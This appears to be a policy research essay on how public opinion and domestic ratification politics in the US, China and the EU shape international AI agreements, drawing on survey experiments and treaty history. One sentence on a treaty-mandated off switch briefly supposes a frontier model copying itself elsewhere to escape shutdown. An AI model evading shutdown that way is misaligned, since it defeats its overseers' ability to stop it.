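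People also thought a joint tax would share the costs more fairly and do more good. When Bechtel and colleagues told some respondents that the tax would prevent only a few of the harms of climate change, whether other countries took part made almost no difference to their support.

*Domestic provision of global public goods* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2022) reports experiments in the United States and China. News that other countries had cut emissions raised support for further cuts at home, but news that they had increased emissions did not always lower it. The response depended on which country the news was about and on what the respondent's own country had done before.

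These results probably understate how much cheating would matter for AI. If France cuts emissions and other countries don't, the world still warms a little less, and the cuts don't give a rival power over France. If the United States stopped training frontier models while China continued in secret, Americans could lose much of the safety they hoped for and also face a stronger rival. People who would accept a carbon tax even if other countries didn't adopt one might well refuse to pause AI on the same terms.

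Someone who fears that China would break its promises might reasonably insist on inspections or reject a slowdown altogether. But that fear is a poor reason to prefer national rules to international ones, because an American law doesn't bind Chinese developers at all.

### Being able to vote out the rule-makers

National control can offer both sovereignty, a country's right to make its own laws, and accountability, the public's ability to punish those who make them badly. If Congress passes a foolish AI law, Americans can elect a different Congress to repeal it. They cannot vote out the head of an international agency, and they would need other countries' consent to rewrite a treaty.

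International meetings can also seem distant. Tech Policy Press' *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit* argues that the UN's AI dialogue reaches organisations with the means to take part. The dialogue does not naturally reach low-income families in Albuquerque or Rio de Janeiro's quilombola communities, whose ancestors escaped slavery and who associate AI with surveillance.

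Sovereignty influences some voters. When the pollster Lord Ashcroft asked Leave voters for their main reason on the day of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, about half chose the principle that decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK. But by 2025, Britons trusted the EU to regulate AI almost as much as they trusted their own country. Even among people with a favourable view of Reform UK, the party of the Brexit campaigner Nigel Farage, 46% trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 63% of those with an unfavourable view.

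The gap was wider in Germany, where 43% of people who liked the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of those who disliked it. Sympathy with the US administration may explain the supporters' answers better than a wish to keep control at home. Their distrust of the EU is consistent with a defence of sovereignty, since such parties generally oppose EU power, but they also trusted the United States on AI more than other Germans did, even though Germans have no vote in American elections.

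Similarly, within most countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans trusted it to do so in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump took office, compared with 36% of Democrats. People seem to trust national control more when their own party is in power, which is different from trusting it because they can vote the other party out.

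China is the clearest counterexample to the idea that people prefer national control because they can vote out their own government. Its people cannot remove their government in a competitive election, yet they were the only public in the seven-country experiment to prefer national rules. In the same experiment, even people who valued sovereignty above cooperation did not, on average, prefer national rules.

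None of this rules out accountability as a motive. A better test would offer people identical AI rules from different bodies, such as a national parliament, an elected international assembly and a panel of appointed experts. If voters accepted the elected assembly but rejected the panel, they would be objecting to a lack of accountability rather than to international control itself.

### What leaders say about a race

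People often adopt the views of politicians they support on unfamiliar subjects. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". An American who hears that AI is a race might conclude that any international rule would put the country at a disadvantage.

RAND's survey found similar attitudes among the public. Some 37% of Americans gave American leadership in AI the highest rating for importance. The plan cannot have caused these answers, because RAND carried out the survey in March and April, before the plan came out. Earlier speeches may have done so, and so may the success of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's American stores that January. Politicians may also talk about a race because voters already like the idea of winning one.

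Only an experiment can separate these possibilities. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 study came close to doing so, but the article it gave participants about staying ahead of China had no clear effect on their support for cooperation. A speech by a politician they admired might have had a clearer effect.

Official warnings do not always change what people do. RAND notes that a third of American adults said they used TikTok, despite years of calls to shut down the Chinese-owned app on national security grounds.

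The Chinese preference for national rules conflicts with Beijing's support for AI governance through the UN, but it may reflect Chinese leaders' calls for technological self-reliance.

### Is it reasonable to prefer national control?

There are good arguments for national control that don't depend on prejudice or on a mistake about AI. Calling this preference a bias implies that people would drop it if they thought more clearly, which might be true of some.

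One reason to keep control at home is that governments owe their own citizens more than they owe foreigners. Mutz and Kim note that political theorists consider such special duties reasonable, but don't think they justify exploiting outsiders or rejecting a deal that benefits everyone. Mutz and Kim doubt that duty explains Americans' views on trade, because people with a strong national identity tend to oppose welfare programmes that would help poorer Americans. That is a fair criticism of some people's motives, but it doesn't show that governments have no such duty.

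Another argument for national control is that early AI rules are likely to contain errors. A legislature can correct its own law, while changing a treaty may require the agreement of governments that benefit from the error. Countries that try different rules can also learn from each other's failures, whereas under a single global rule they would all make the same mistake.

People may also distrust the governments that would share control. An international AI agency would probably include governments that imprison their critics. Citizens of a democracy could reasonably refuse to give those governments a say over research at home or access to lists of the scientists who do it. People in smaller countries could worry instead that the United States and China would write the rules and everyone else would have to obey them.

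These arguments are strongest where national law can deal with the problem, as it can with police use of AI. But Germany cannot order an American or Chinese company to stop training a dangerous model, so its control over frontier AI is largely a right to regulate what others have built. German voters can remove only their own government, not the ones that supervise the leading laboratories. An international agreement with inspections would reduce Germany's formal independence but could give Germans more influence over the danger.

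Many of the leading AI laboratories are in the United States, so national rules would give Americans real power over much of the risk, and they would give up more than Germans by sharing that power. An American can therefore reasonably be less interested in international rules than a German who is equally afraid of AI. But American law cannot stop a Chinese laboratory, and controlling only American laboratories protects Americans less as Chinese models become more capable.

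## How does public opinion limit what governments can sign?

A government can keep an international promise only if enough people at home approve of or at least accept it. Distrust of China or attachment to national control can therefore block an AI agreement that both governments want. Public support is less effective at getting an agreement approved. In 1999 the US Senate rejected a nuclear treaty that most Americans favoured, and half the public was unaware that it had done so.

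### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign counterparts at one table and with legislators, officials, interest groups and advisers from their own country at another, and needs enough of the domestic group to accept the result. Robert Strauss, who led American trade talks in the 1970s, recalled spending as much time negotiating with Congress, industry and unions at home as with foreign governments.

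Putnam uses "ratification" to mean domestic approval of an international deal, whether given by vote or informally. If unions refuse to cooperate with spending cuts that their government has promised its creditors, they have in effect voted the deal down. Ratification does not have to be democratic. In 1930, for example, Japan's armed forces had a special say over a naval treaty. An AI agreement might need the cooperation of intelligence agencies, chipmakers and the laboratories that would have to let inspectors in.

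A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would win approval there, and two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Both countries have to approve the same text, so if legislators rewrite a clause, the diplomats have to renegotiate. The choice at home is therefore between the agreement on offer and no agreement. The University of Maryland's yes-or-no question about an AI treaty comes closer to this choice than the seven-country experiment does, but in a real ratification fight, opponents would also bring up the costs.

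Suppose country A is negotiating limits on frontier AI with country B, and the burden on A is scored from 0 (no sacrifice) to 10 (the loss of its whole frontier industry). A's ratifiers will accept at most 4, and B insists on at least 3, so a deal with a burden from 3 to 4 can win approval in both countries. Then A's opposition party warns that the deal would hand the lead to B. If the warning means A's ratifiers will accept at most 2, no deal can win approval in both countries, even if both leaders still want one.

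| Most that A's ratifiers will accept | Burdens both countries can approve | Burden if they split the difference |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 3 to 4 | 3.5 |
| **3.2** | 3 to 3.2 | 3.1 |
| **2** | None | No deal |

A small win-set can also be an advantage. If A's ceiling is 3.2 instead of 4, its negotiator can truthfully say that A cannot accept anything above 3.2, and A ends up with a lighter burden. During the Panama Canal negotiations, according to Putnam, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. An American negotiator could likewise tell Beijing that voters who distrust the Chinese Communist Party will never accept a deal without intrusive inspections. But China might not believe this, and politicians who stir up distrust to strengthen their negotiator may end up with no deal.

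A leader can also misjudge the legislature and sign an agreement that goes slightly further than it will accept. The country then breaks its promise without having meant to cheat, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Inspectors cannot prevent this, and other governments may mistake it for bad faith. A leader who never wanted to keep a promise can also blame the legislature for dropping it, and other governments may believe the excuse.

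Ratifiers will accept more when they expect worse outcomes without an agreement. Putnam expected self-sufficient countries like the United States to have smaller win-sets, because most of their citizens lose little when talks fail. People who think an AI race could kill them have much more to lose if talks fail. If an accident convinced A's ratifiers of this danger and raised their ceiling to 5, the range of possible deals would grow from one point to two.

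Foreign pressure sometimes helps a leader win an argument at home. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to free its oil prices, and both eventually did. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt posed as reluctant but privately wanted the stimulus, which his finance ministry and the banks opposed. The political scientist Robert Putnam concluded that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority within each government already wanted what the other side was demanding. American officials who favour limiting the pace of AI development might similarly be able to argue that China will accept a limit only if the United States does.

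### What Washington would need

The US Constitution lets a president make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree. When all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Neither party holds 67 seats, so a treaty needs support from both. A president can avoid the two-thirds requirement with a congressional-executive agreement, which both houses approve by passing an ordinary law, or a sole executive agreement, in which the president commits the country alone.

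| Form | Approval it needs | What a later president can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaty** | Two thirds of the Senate | Withdraw, as past presidents have done without a Senate vote |
| **Congressional-executive agreement** | A majority in each house | Try to leave, though only Congress can repeal the law behind it |
| **Sole executive agreement** | The president's | Leave, after any notice period |

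US trade deals usually go through both houses of Congress. In the 1960s, American negotiators promised to abolish a customs rule, but Congress refused. Putnam describes a 1974 law meant to reassure other countries by guaranteeing trade agreements a straight yes-or-no vote. Congress could pass a similar law for AI agreements, which would then need a simple majority in each house instead of the votes of 67 senators.

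A president acting alone can agree to talk, send warnings or compare testing methods, so the new US-China channel for AI incidents needed no vote in Congress. Limits on training are harder because a president who promised Beijing a cap would need legal power to impose it on American companies. Export controls, which officials have already used against Anthropic, provide some of that power, but a lasting cap on training at home would probably require an act of Congress. A 1961 arms control law also bars presidents from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or new legislation, and lawyers could argue over whether a frontier model counts as an armament.

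No matter how the United States joins an international agreement, a later president can withdraw from it. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking the Senate. President Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement on executive authority in 2016. Trump withdrew from it, Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again.

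The possibility that a later US president would withdraw is a serious problem for the MIRI treaty, whose halt might last decades. A 20-year halt would span five presidential elections. If each election had a 20% chance of producing a president who withdrew, the halt would have about a 33% chance of lasting. Chinese leaders would have to weigh that risk before giving up anything they could not quickly recover.

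### Approval in China and the EU

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties. It does not defy the Communist Party's leaders, so the bargaining happens earlier, within the party, the government and the armed forces. Xi Jinping is therefore less likely than an American president to have a treaty unexpectedly rejected at home. He also has less leverage in negotiations, because he can't warn other countries that 34 senators would block the treaty.

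Chinese leaders still pay attention to public opinion, especially nationalist anger. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has argued that Beijing permits or stops anti-foreign protests partly to show other governments how firm its position is. In 1999 the authorities let crowds throw stones at the US embassy after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade. They held protesters back in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. The Chinese public's preference for national AI rules is probably too weak to put much pressure on Xi by itself. A deal that let American inspectors into Chinese data centres could create more pressure, though the government would largely control how people heard about it.

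An agreement can fail at several stages in the EU. The Commission usually negotiates, ministers from the member states approve the result, and the European Parliament must consent to many kinds of agreement. In 2012 Parliament rejected ACTA, a treaty against counterfeiting and online piracy, by 478 votes to 39. The EU and 22 of its members had already signed it, but people across Europe had protested in the streets because they feared it would restrict internet freedom.

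If an EU agreement also covers powers that belong to the member states, each of them has to ratify it. National security is one of those powers, so an AI treaty that covered military data centres would probably need approval from every member state. This gives small groups great influence. In 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, nearly stopped the EU from signing a trade agreement with Canada.

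### Kyoto and the terms the Senate ruled out

Legislators can narrow a negotiation long before they receive a treaty. In July 1997, less than five months before a climate conference in Kyoto, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. In the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), senators opposed signing any climate agreement that would do either of two things:

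- require new emission limits from industrialised countries without also requiring "new specific scheduled commitments" from developing countries in the same period
- seriously harm the American economy.

The senators named China, India and Brazil among the countries the planned terms would exempt. They warned of lost jobs, trade disadvantages and higher energy costs, and wanted the government to attach a detailed cost estimate to any agreement it sent them.

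The resolution had no legal force, as an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997) noted, but it clearly showed negotiators the limits of the American win-set. According to Byrd (1998), in *Global Climate Change*, six senators went to Kyoto to follow the talks. The Clinton administration nevertheless signed a protocol that set no emission targets for developing countries. It never submitted the protocol to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

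An AI agreement that bound the United States and China equally would meet a condition like the Senate's first one, but it could still fail one like the second. The MIRI treaty probably would, because of its cost to American industry. A deal that limited American companies immediately and Chinese companies only later would probably fail both conditions.

The Byrd–Hagel resolution is better evidence of what senators were willing to defend at home than of what voters thought. The senators listed economic fears but cited no polls, and companies facing higher energy bills had a reason to lobby them.

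### A popular treaty that failed

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have banned all nuclear test explosions. In October 1999 senators rejected it by 51 votes to 48, mostly along party lines, as the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* reported. The treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed for a two-thirds majority, and it would also have lost under a simple majority rule.

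Supporters of the treaty had good reason to think that the public was with them. One senator told the chamber that supporters had carried out a poll at senators' urging, and that Americans backed the treaty by 82% to 14% (Congressional Record). The week after the vote, Gallup asked half of its sample whether the Senate should have ratified or defeated the treaty, and 59% chose ratification while 29% chose defeat. Gallup gave the other half a third option, to withdraw the treaty and consider it later, and 44% chose ratification, 21% withdrawal and 19% defeat. Support for ratification was a quarter lower when people could choose to postpone the decision.

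Only 26% of Gallup's respondents knew that the Senate had defeated the test ban treaty, and 8% had followed the arguments very closely. In Pew Research Center's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood* (1999), 47% of Americans called the rejection a bad thing and 26% called it a good thing. Republicans were evenly divided, at 37% each, so Republican senators who voted no had little to fear from their own supporters.

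The campaign for the treaty may have hastened its defeat. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* reports that in July 1999 a group of senators from both parties cited overwhelming public support when they called for prompt action. According to the Acronym Institute, the Republican leaders Trent Lott and Jesse Helms then suddenly reversed course and scheduled a vote. President Clinton wanted to postpone it once it was clear that the treaty would lose, but Lott and Helms went ahead.

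Many of the senators who voted against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 did not want to resume nuclear tests. The International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), a US government publication, describes a consensus among Republican senators that the country should continue its own moratorium on testing. They accepted the restraint but wanted to keep it under national control, where a later government could end it.

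### Would voters notice an AI treaty?

The test ban vote suggests a possible reason not to study public opinion on AI agreements at all. If few voters care about such treaties, companies, security agencies and political leaders will decide what governments sign, whatever people tell pollsters.

Evidence from the American midterm elections of November 2026 partly supports this. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan reported that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). AI also came last of 13 issues in a September poll for a group founded by Alex Bores, a New York Democrat whom the AI industry had campaigned against (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*). In a survey covered by PBS News (*AP Voter Poll*, 2026), about four in ten voters named the economy the country's most important issue,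 and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

Other questions made AI look much more important. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, compares three surveys:

- In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.
- In the AP poll, about one in four called AI data centres crucial.
- In a poll by TrueDot.ai that OpenAI paid for, 3% named data centres as the most important issue in their vote.

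Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) used exit polls to argue that most voters considered data centres a top issue, but voters could rate many issues highly. In NBC's poll, 90% rated government corruption as a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living.

TrueDot also tested the wording of its question. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said they had. Many people will say an issue influenced their vote unless a pollster first lets them say that it made no difference.

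Opposition to data centres is also a poor guide to views on a treaty. Voters chose restrictions in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures that Lundry tracked, but their most common worry about data centres was higher electricity bills (23%), ahead of harm from AI (15%). Someone who votes against a data centre next door may be happy for the country to build it elsewhere.

Still, data centres show how quickly a technical subject can become political. The public was evenly split on them in a September 2025 poll, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that little more than a year later, big majorities of voters opposed having one in their own community. Democrats who took a hard line against data centres won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according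 to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

It is harder to tell how many votes the issue changed. Ohioans who opposed a local data centre voted for Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the state's Senate race, according to CBS News (2026). But Democrats across the country were more likely than Republicans to oppose local data centres (87% to 62%), so party loyalty could explain much of the link.

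The elections also suggest that companies do not always get their way. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include Silicon Valley investors and an OpenAI co-founder, started with about $100 million in promised funding. Yet *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. Bores, one of the industry's main targets, did lose his bid for Congress.

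Public indifference makes it easier for a president to sign a modest agreement, but also for 34 senators to block a treaty without losing votes over it at the next election. Putnam expected the people with the most at stake to have special influence over ratification. For an AI treaty, these would include developers, chipmakers and security agencies. An intelligence agency that objects to foreign inspectors has to persuade only the president or a few dozen senators.

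More public attention might not help a treaty's supporters. In Putnam's account, political controversy often brings in people who are less worried about failing to reach an agreement, which shrinks the win-set. A cap on American training would become major news once it reached the Senate, and opponents could pay for advertisements warning of a Chinese lead. The drop in support for limits in the 2024 before-and-after survey suggests that such warnings can work. Woodrow Wilson toured the United States in 1919 to rally support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate still rejected it.

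Supporters of an AI treaty would start with a public that wants action. Most voters in an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). To do better than the test ban's supporters, AI treaty supporters would have to persuade senators that voters will remember how each senator voted.

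## Which terms make an agreement easier to support at home?

Voters are more willing to support an international agreement when it costs their country little and many other countries join and pay a fair share. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on climate change and vaccines. The one large experiment on the design of AI agreements also found that people like broad membership, but it did not mention any cost.

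### An experiment in six countries

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 adults in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between June and August 2024. Respondents saw pairs of proposals for governing AI internationally and picked one from each pair. Four features varied at random:

- **Members:** 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries.
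- **Who leads the drafting:** the United States, China, the EU, the UN, or India and Brazil.
- **Enforcement:** global, multilateral, domestic or none.
- **Subject:** user data, job losses, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or AI risks in general.

In the combined results from all six countries, respondents most strongly preferred broad participation. They also preferred agreements with UN-led drafting and some enforcement. A UN draft might therefore be easier to defend in both Washington and Beijing than one written by the other country, though the US government has rejected central control of AI by international bodies.

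Agreements on user data had the most support, even though the same people most often named autonomous weapons and job losses as their main concerns. Gallego and colleagues suggest that people may expect privacy rules to work better than rules on weapons or jobs.

The experiment did not test a deal between the United States and China alone. The smallest agreement had 40 members, and the two countries never led the drafting together. All the options were international, so the results do not show whether people would prefer national rules. But respondents also rated each proposal separately, and Gallego and colleagues report considerable support for global AI governance, somewhat higher among young and highly educated people.

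### What climate and vaccine agreements add

*Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012), an earlier experiment on climate treaties, surveyed 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared four pairs of agreements, which differed in their cost to households, how countries shared that cost, who took part, who monitored compliance and what a country paid for missing its target.

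Cost mattered most. An agreement that cost 1% of national income, or about $107 a month for an average American household, was 10 points less popular than one that cost half as much. Membership came next. Support rose by 9 points when 80 countries took part instead of 20, and by 15 points when 160 did. (A Stanford University summary of the published study gives a gain of about 15 points for 80 countries.)

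People seem to value broad membership partly because it makes a treaty more effective and partly because it seems fair. Bechtel and Scheve asked respondents how much of a gift card they would share with another winner, depending on what that winner gave them. Those who matched the other person's generosity most closely were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries in a climate agreement.

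*A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan, 2013) found that better terms turned majority opposition into majority support in three of four countries. In the fourth, the United States, they raised support from 29% to 47%.

Nair and Peyton (2022), in *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, found a similar pattern during the COVID-19 pandemic. Americans put compatriots first. When they chose between two potential vaccine recipients, being American raised a person's chances of being chosen by 20 points. Yet many of the same people supported agreements to help other countries if the terms were right. The table compares the effects on support in the two studies, in percentage points.

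| Change in the agreement | Climate, four countries | Vaccines, United States |
|---|---|---|
| **More members** | +15 (from 20 to 160 countries) | +11 (from 20 to 170 countries) |
| **Rich countries pay more than poor ones, instead of paying everything** | About +5 to +7 | About +7 |
| **Higher cost** | −10 (from 0.5% to 1% of national income) | −18 (from $1 to $20 per household) |

In a second vaccine experiment, with 4,214 Americans, Nair and Peyton varied the total cost, America's share and what the money would buy. One possible agreement would help the countries most at risk for five years, with America paying $25 billion, half the cost. It would beat a random alternative 60% of the time if the money bought American-made vaccines, but 49% if it bought foreign-made ones. Buying out vaccine patents did best, at 62%. These percentages don't measure how many Americans would vote for an agreement.

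An AI treaty might not raise household bills. Its main drawback could be that a country loses its lead in AI, which neither study tested. The studies are therefore a better guide to which terms people like than to how much those terms would affect support for an AI treaty.

### Reciprocal steps

People who fear that China will cheat may find small, reciprocal steps easier to accept than a full limit on the first day, because the United States would lose little if the exchange broke down. For example, the United States could open one data centre to Chinese inspectors and China could open one in return, with neither going further until the other had kept its word. The United States and the Soviet Union took reciprocal steps in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later, and neither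 leader had to get a treaty ratified.

A later climate experiment by Bechtel and colleagues suggests that people accept costs more easily when other countries bear them too, but that most of the resistance remains. In Germany, for example, the research cluster ECONtribute reports that when household carbon costs rose, support fell by seven points if costs abroad stayed low and by about five if other industrialised countries also imposed high costs.

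Reaching a full limit through reciprocal steps takes time. If it took six steps of six months each, developers could keep racing for much of those three years. Because training takes fewer chips each year, the limit might be much harder to enforce by the time it took effect.

### Waiting for rivals to join

A treaty can include a clause that brings it into force only after certain countries have ratified it. Such a clause addresses the fear that America would stop while China continued, and it would help meet the Senate's pre-Kyoto demand that rivals accept commitments in the same period.

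The drawback is that every country on the list gets a veto, and no country has to limit anything until all of them ratify. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which 44 named states must ratify before it takes effect, opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force.

Negotiators could instead require members to together hold a certain share of the world's AI computing power. Suppose the United States had 70%, China 15% and everyone else 15%. Members could reach a threshold of 80% without China, but not one of 90%. With the 90% threshold, a third country could block the treaty alone only if it held more than 10%.

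A treaty between two countries could cover most frontier AI, but voters might still see it as small. In the climate experiment, Bechtel and Scheve varied both the number of member countries and their share of world emissions. The share had a smaller effect on support than the number did, even though the share is a better guide to whether a treaty can work.

### A way out

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A similar clause in an AI treaty would reassure people who worry about giving up authority, because their government could leave if the treaty turned out badly.

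It is unclear how many voters this would win over. Nair and Peyton varied the length of the vaccine agreements in their study from one to nine years, and length made no clear difference to support. A long spending programme differs from a treaty that a country cannot leave, but the result gives little reason to think that most voters look closely at how long a commitment lasts, though senators probably would.

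A state could use its membership to prepare to leave, storing chips and refining its methods while its rivals held back. It could then give notice and start training as soon as it was free to. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. A year's notice, with inspectors staying until the end, would give other members more time to respond.

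An American president can already leave most treaties, so for the United States an exit clause may reduce safety less than it seems to. It could even improve safety by making a sudden departure a breach of the treaty.

### Shared benefits

An agreement could give members access to medicines, software or computing power that frontier AI makes possible. Sharing these benefits would address the worry that safety means giving up progress, and would give countries without a frontier laboratory a reason to join. The vaccine results suggest that Americans would support sharing more if it also created business at home. For instance, renting out computing power in American data centres might be more popular than paying for new data centres abroad.

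Favouring allies may make an agreement less popular. Vaccine agreements that favoured American allies were chosen in 47% of their pairings, compared with 53% for those that put the countries most at risk first. Americans may feel differently about AI, since most would like to develop it with allies.

China is the biggest difficulty. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May survey of 1,068 American citizens, 53% said US companies should not share AI research with Chinese companies, and 10% said they should. More people, 39%, favoured sharing medical research. Americans might therefore accept giving China drugs that AI helped discover, but object to sharing the methods behind the AI.

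Safety is also a reason not to share methods, since they would help a rival build stronger models if the agreement collapsed. But a country that is behind may want exactly those methods in return for giving up its chance to win. Sharing the income or services from frontier AI also carries a risk. If dozens of governments come to depend on them, they will have a reason to oppose any limit that slows AI development.

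### A narrow subject

A treaty that covers only one clear danger interferes less with other AI development and regulation. That should appeal to people who worry about slowing progress or about foreign control of ordinary AI policy.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). They preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, however, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. Many people evidently see a halt as better than no regulation but worse than enforceable rules.

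In the same survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. A treaty requiring one would be popular and cheap, but the switch would help only if someone noticed the danger in time and the model had not copied itself elsewhere.

A narrow agreement can address what worries the public while letting the wider activity continue. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban dealt with radioactive fallout, which had frightened the public, but it allowed underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. An AI treaty that covered only autonomous weapons or the misuse of personal data could similarly satisfy many voters while laboratories kept training more powerful models.

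### National inspectors

People who distrust foreign inspectors may prefer each government to police its own companies. This protects secrets and keeps authority with the national government. It also gives up a lot of safety, because a government that wants its companies to win has good reason to overlook their violations.

Voters do not seem to insist on national control of monitoring and enforcement. In the climate experiment, an independent commission was a more popular monitor than national governments. But people who were lukewarm about climate cooperation turned against agreements that the UN or Greenpeace would monitor. In the vaccine experiment, the choice of enforcer made little difference on average, but Republicans preferred the US government or an independent commission to the UN or the World Health Organization (WHO), while Democrats favoured the WHO.

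A new commission of technical experts may therefore be the safest choice for a treaty that needs votes from both parties. This is consistent with the preference for UN leadership in the AI experiment, which concerned who leads the drafting. Americans also do not reject international enforcement of AI rules. In the University of Maryland's 2025 survey, 74% supported a ban on autonomous weapons that included an international agency to enforce it.

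An agreement that left enforcement to AI companies would probably be unpopular with Americans. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies.

In 1991 the rivals Brazil and Argentina combined national and foreign inspection by setting up a joint nuclear agency, which sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. American and Chinese officials could check each other's data centres in the same way, without giving a world body access to either country's secrets. But each country would have to admit inspectors from the rival it most suspects of spying.

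Penalties present a similar conflict. Small fines made climate agreements more popular in France and Germany but not in Britain or the United States, and large fines lowered support in all four countries. But weaker penalties deter violations only if inspectors catch more of them. In the earlier two-state example, cutting the penalty from 4 points to 1.25 would raise the share of violations that inspectors must catch from 25% to 80%.

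### Terms that a rival would refuse

A treaty written to please American voters might be useless in a negotiation. According to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, the terms of environmental agreements are usually compromises that all the major participants can accept. Keeping talks moving generally matters more than a coherent design.

Terms that win support for an AI agreement at home could be hard to negotiate abroad. Export controls would do the most to reassure Republicans, but China has strong reason to resist them. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported controls to keep AI software and hardware from adversaries, while only 49% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats supported coordinating with allies on standards.

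Voters may not want the other side to suffer for its own sake, though. In their later climate experiment, Bechtel and colleagues found that people disliked higher costs in other countries about a third as strongly as higher costs in their own. The other countries were major economies in general, and people might feel less generous towards a military rival. Still, the finding suggests that a negotiator need not impose a heavier burden on China just to make a deal popular.

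Negotiators can also offset a concession with something voters like. In the vaccine experiment, buying American-made vaccines instead of foreign ones raised support by about 11 points, more than the 6 points lost when the total cost doubled from $25 billion to $50 billion. American negotiators could likewise accept some inspection by China and ask for broad membership or new business for American data centres in return. This works for average support but may not work in the Senate, where a single hated clause could lose a treaty the last few votes it needs.

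### Broad membership and speed

The most popular feature in the AI experiment is also one of the slowest to obtain. Governments began negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1973 and finished in 1982, but it did not take effect until 1994. Frontier AI would change radically over 21 years.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that only a loose network of institutions can keep up with AI, and that governments should expand this network instead of consolidating it. A network can agree on testing methods faster than 160 countries can agree on a treaty. But it is much less suited to a binding limit on training, because a developer could look for the member with the weakest rules.

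A small group of countries can also start an agreement and let others join later. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had about two dozen signatories on its first day in 1987 and now includes every UN member. It restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

An agreement may not need universal membership to win voters' support either. In the climate experiment, adding the first 60 countries raised support by 9 points, and adding the next 80 raised it by only 6. Few countries can build frontier models, so most additional members of an AI treaty would do little to reduce the danger at first. They would matter later, when they could refuse to host developers trying to escape the rules.

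### Support under attack

In most of these experiments, respondents heard nothing from opponents of the agreement. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, a separate study of the same six countries, Gallego and Kuo tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it and the alternatives to government rules. The arguments about costs reduced support for regulation the most in most policy areas. Opponents of a treaty would presumably rely mainly on those arguments.

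Public support can survive a fair debate. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 74–81% of respondents found the arguments for a ban on autonomous weapons convincing, while 60–64% found the arguments against it convincing. Experts from both sides had reviewed the briefing, but in a real campaign, one side may have far more money, and nobody checks its advertisements for balance.

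Changing the terms of an agreement looks more promising than changing how politicians describe it, especially if the new terms remove a drawback that opponents would otherwise attack. Nair and Peyton tested five messages in favour of American help with global vaccination. The most effective one, which stressed large economic benefits and low costs, raised support by only about a sixth of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. A message about China and Russia using vaccines to gain influence had no clear effect.

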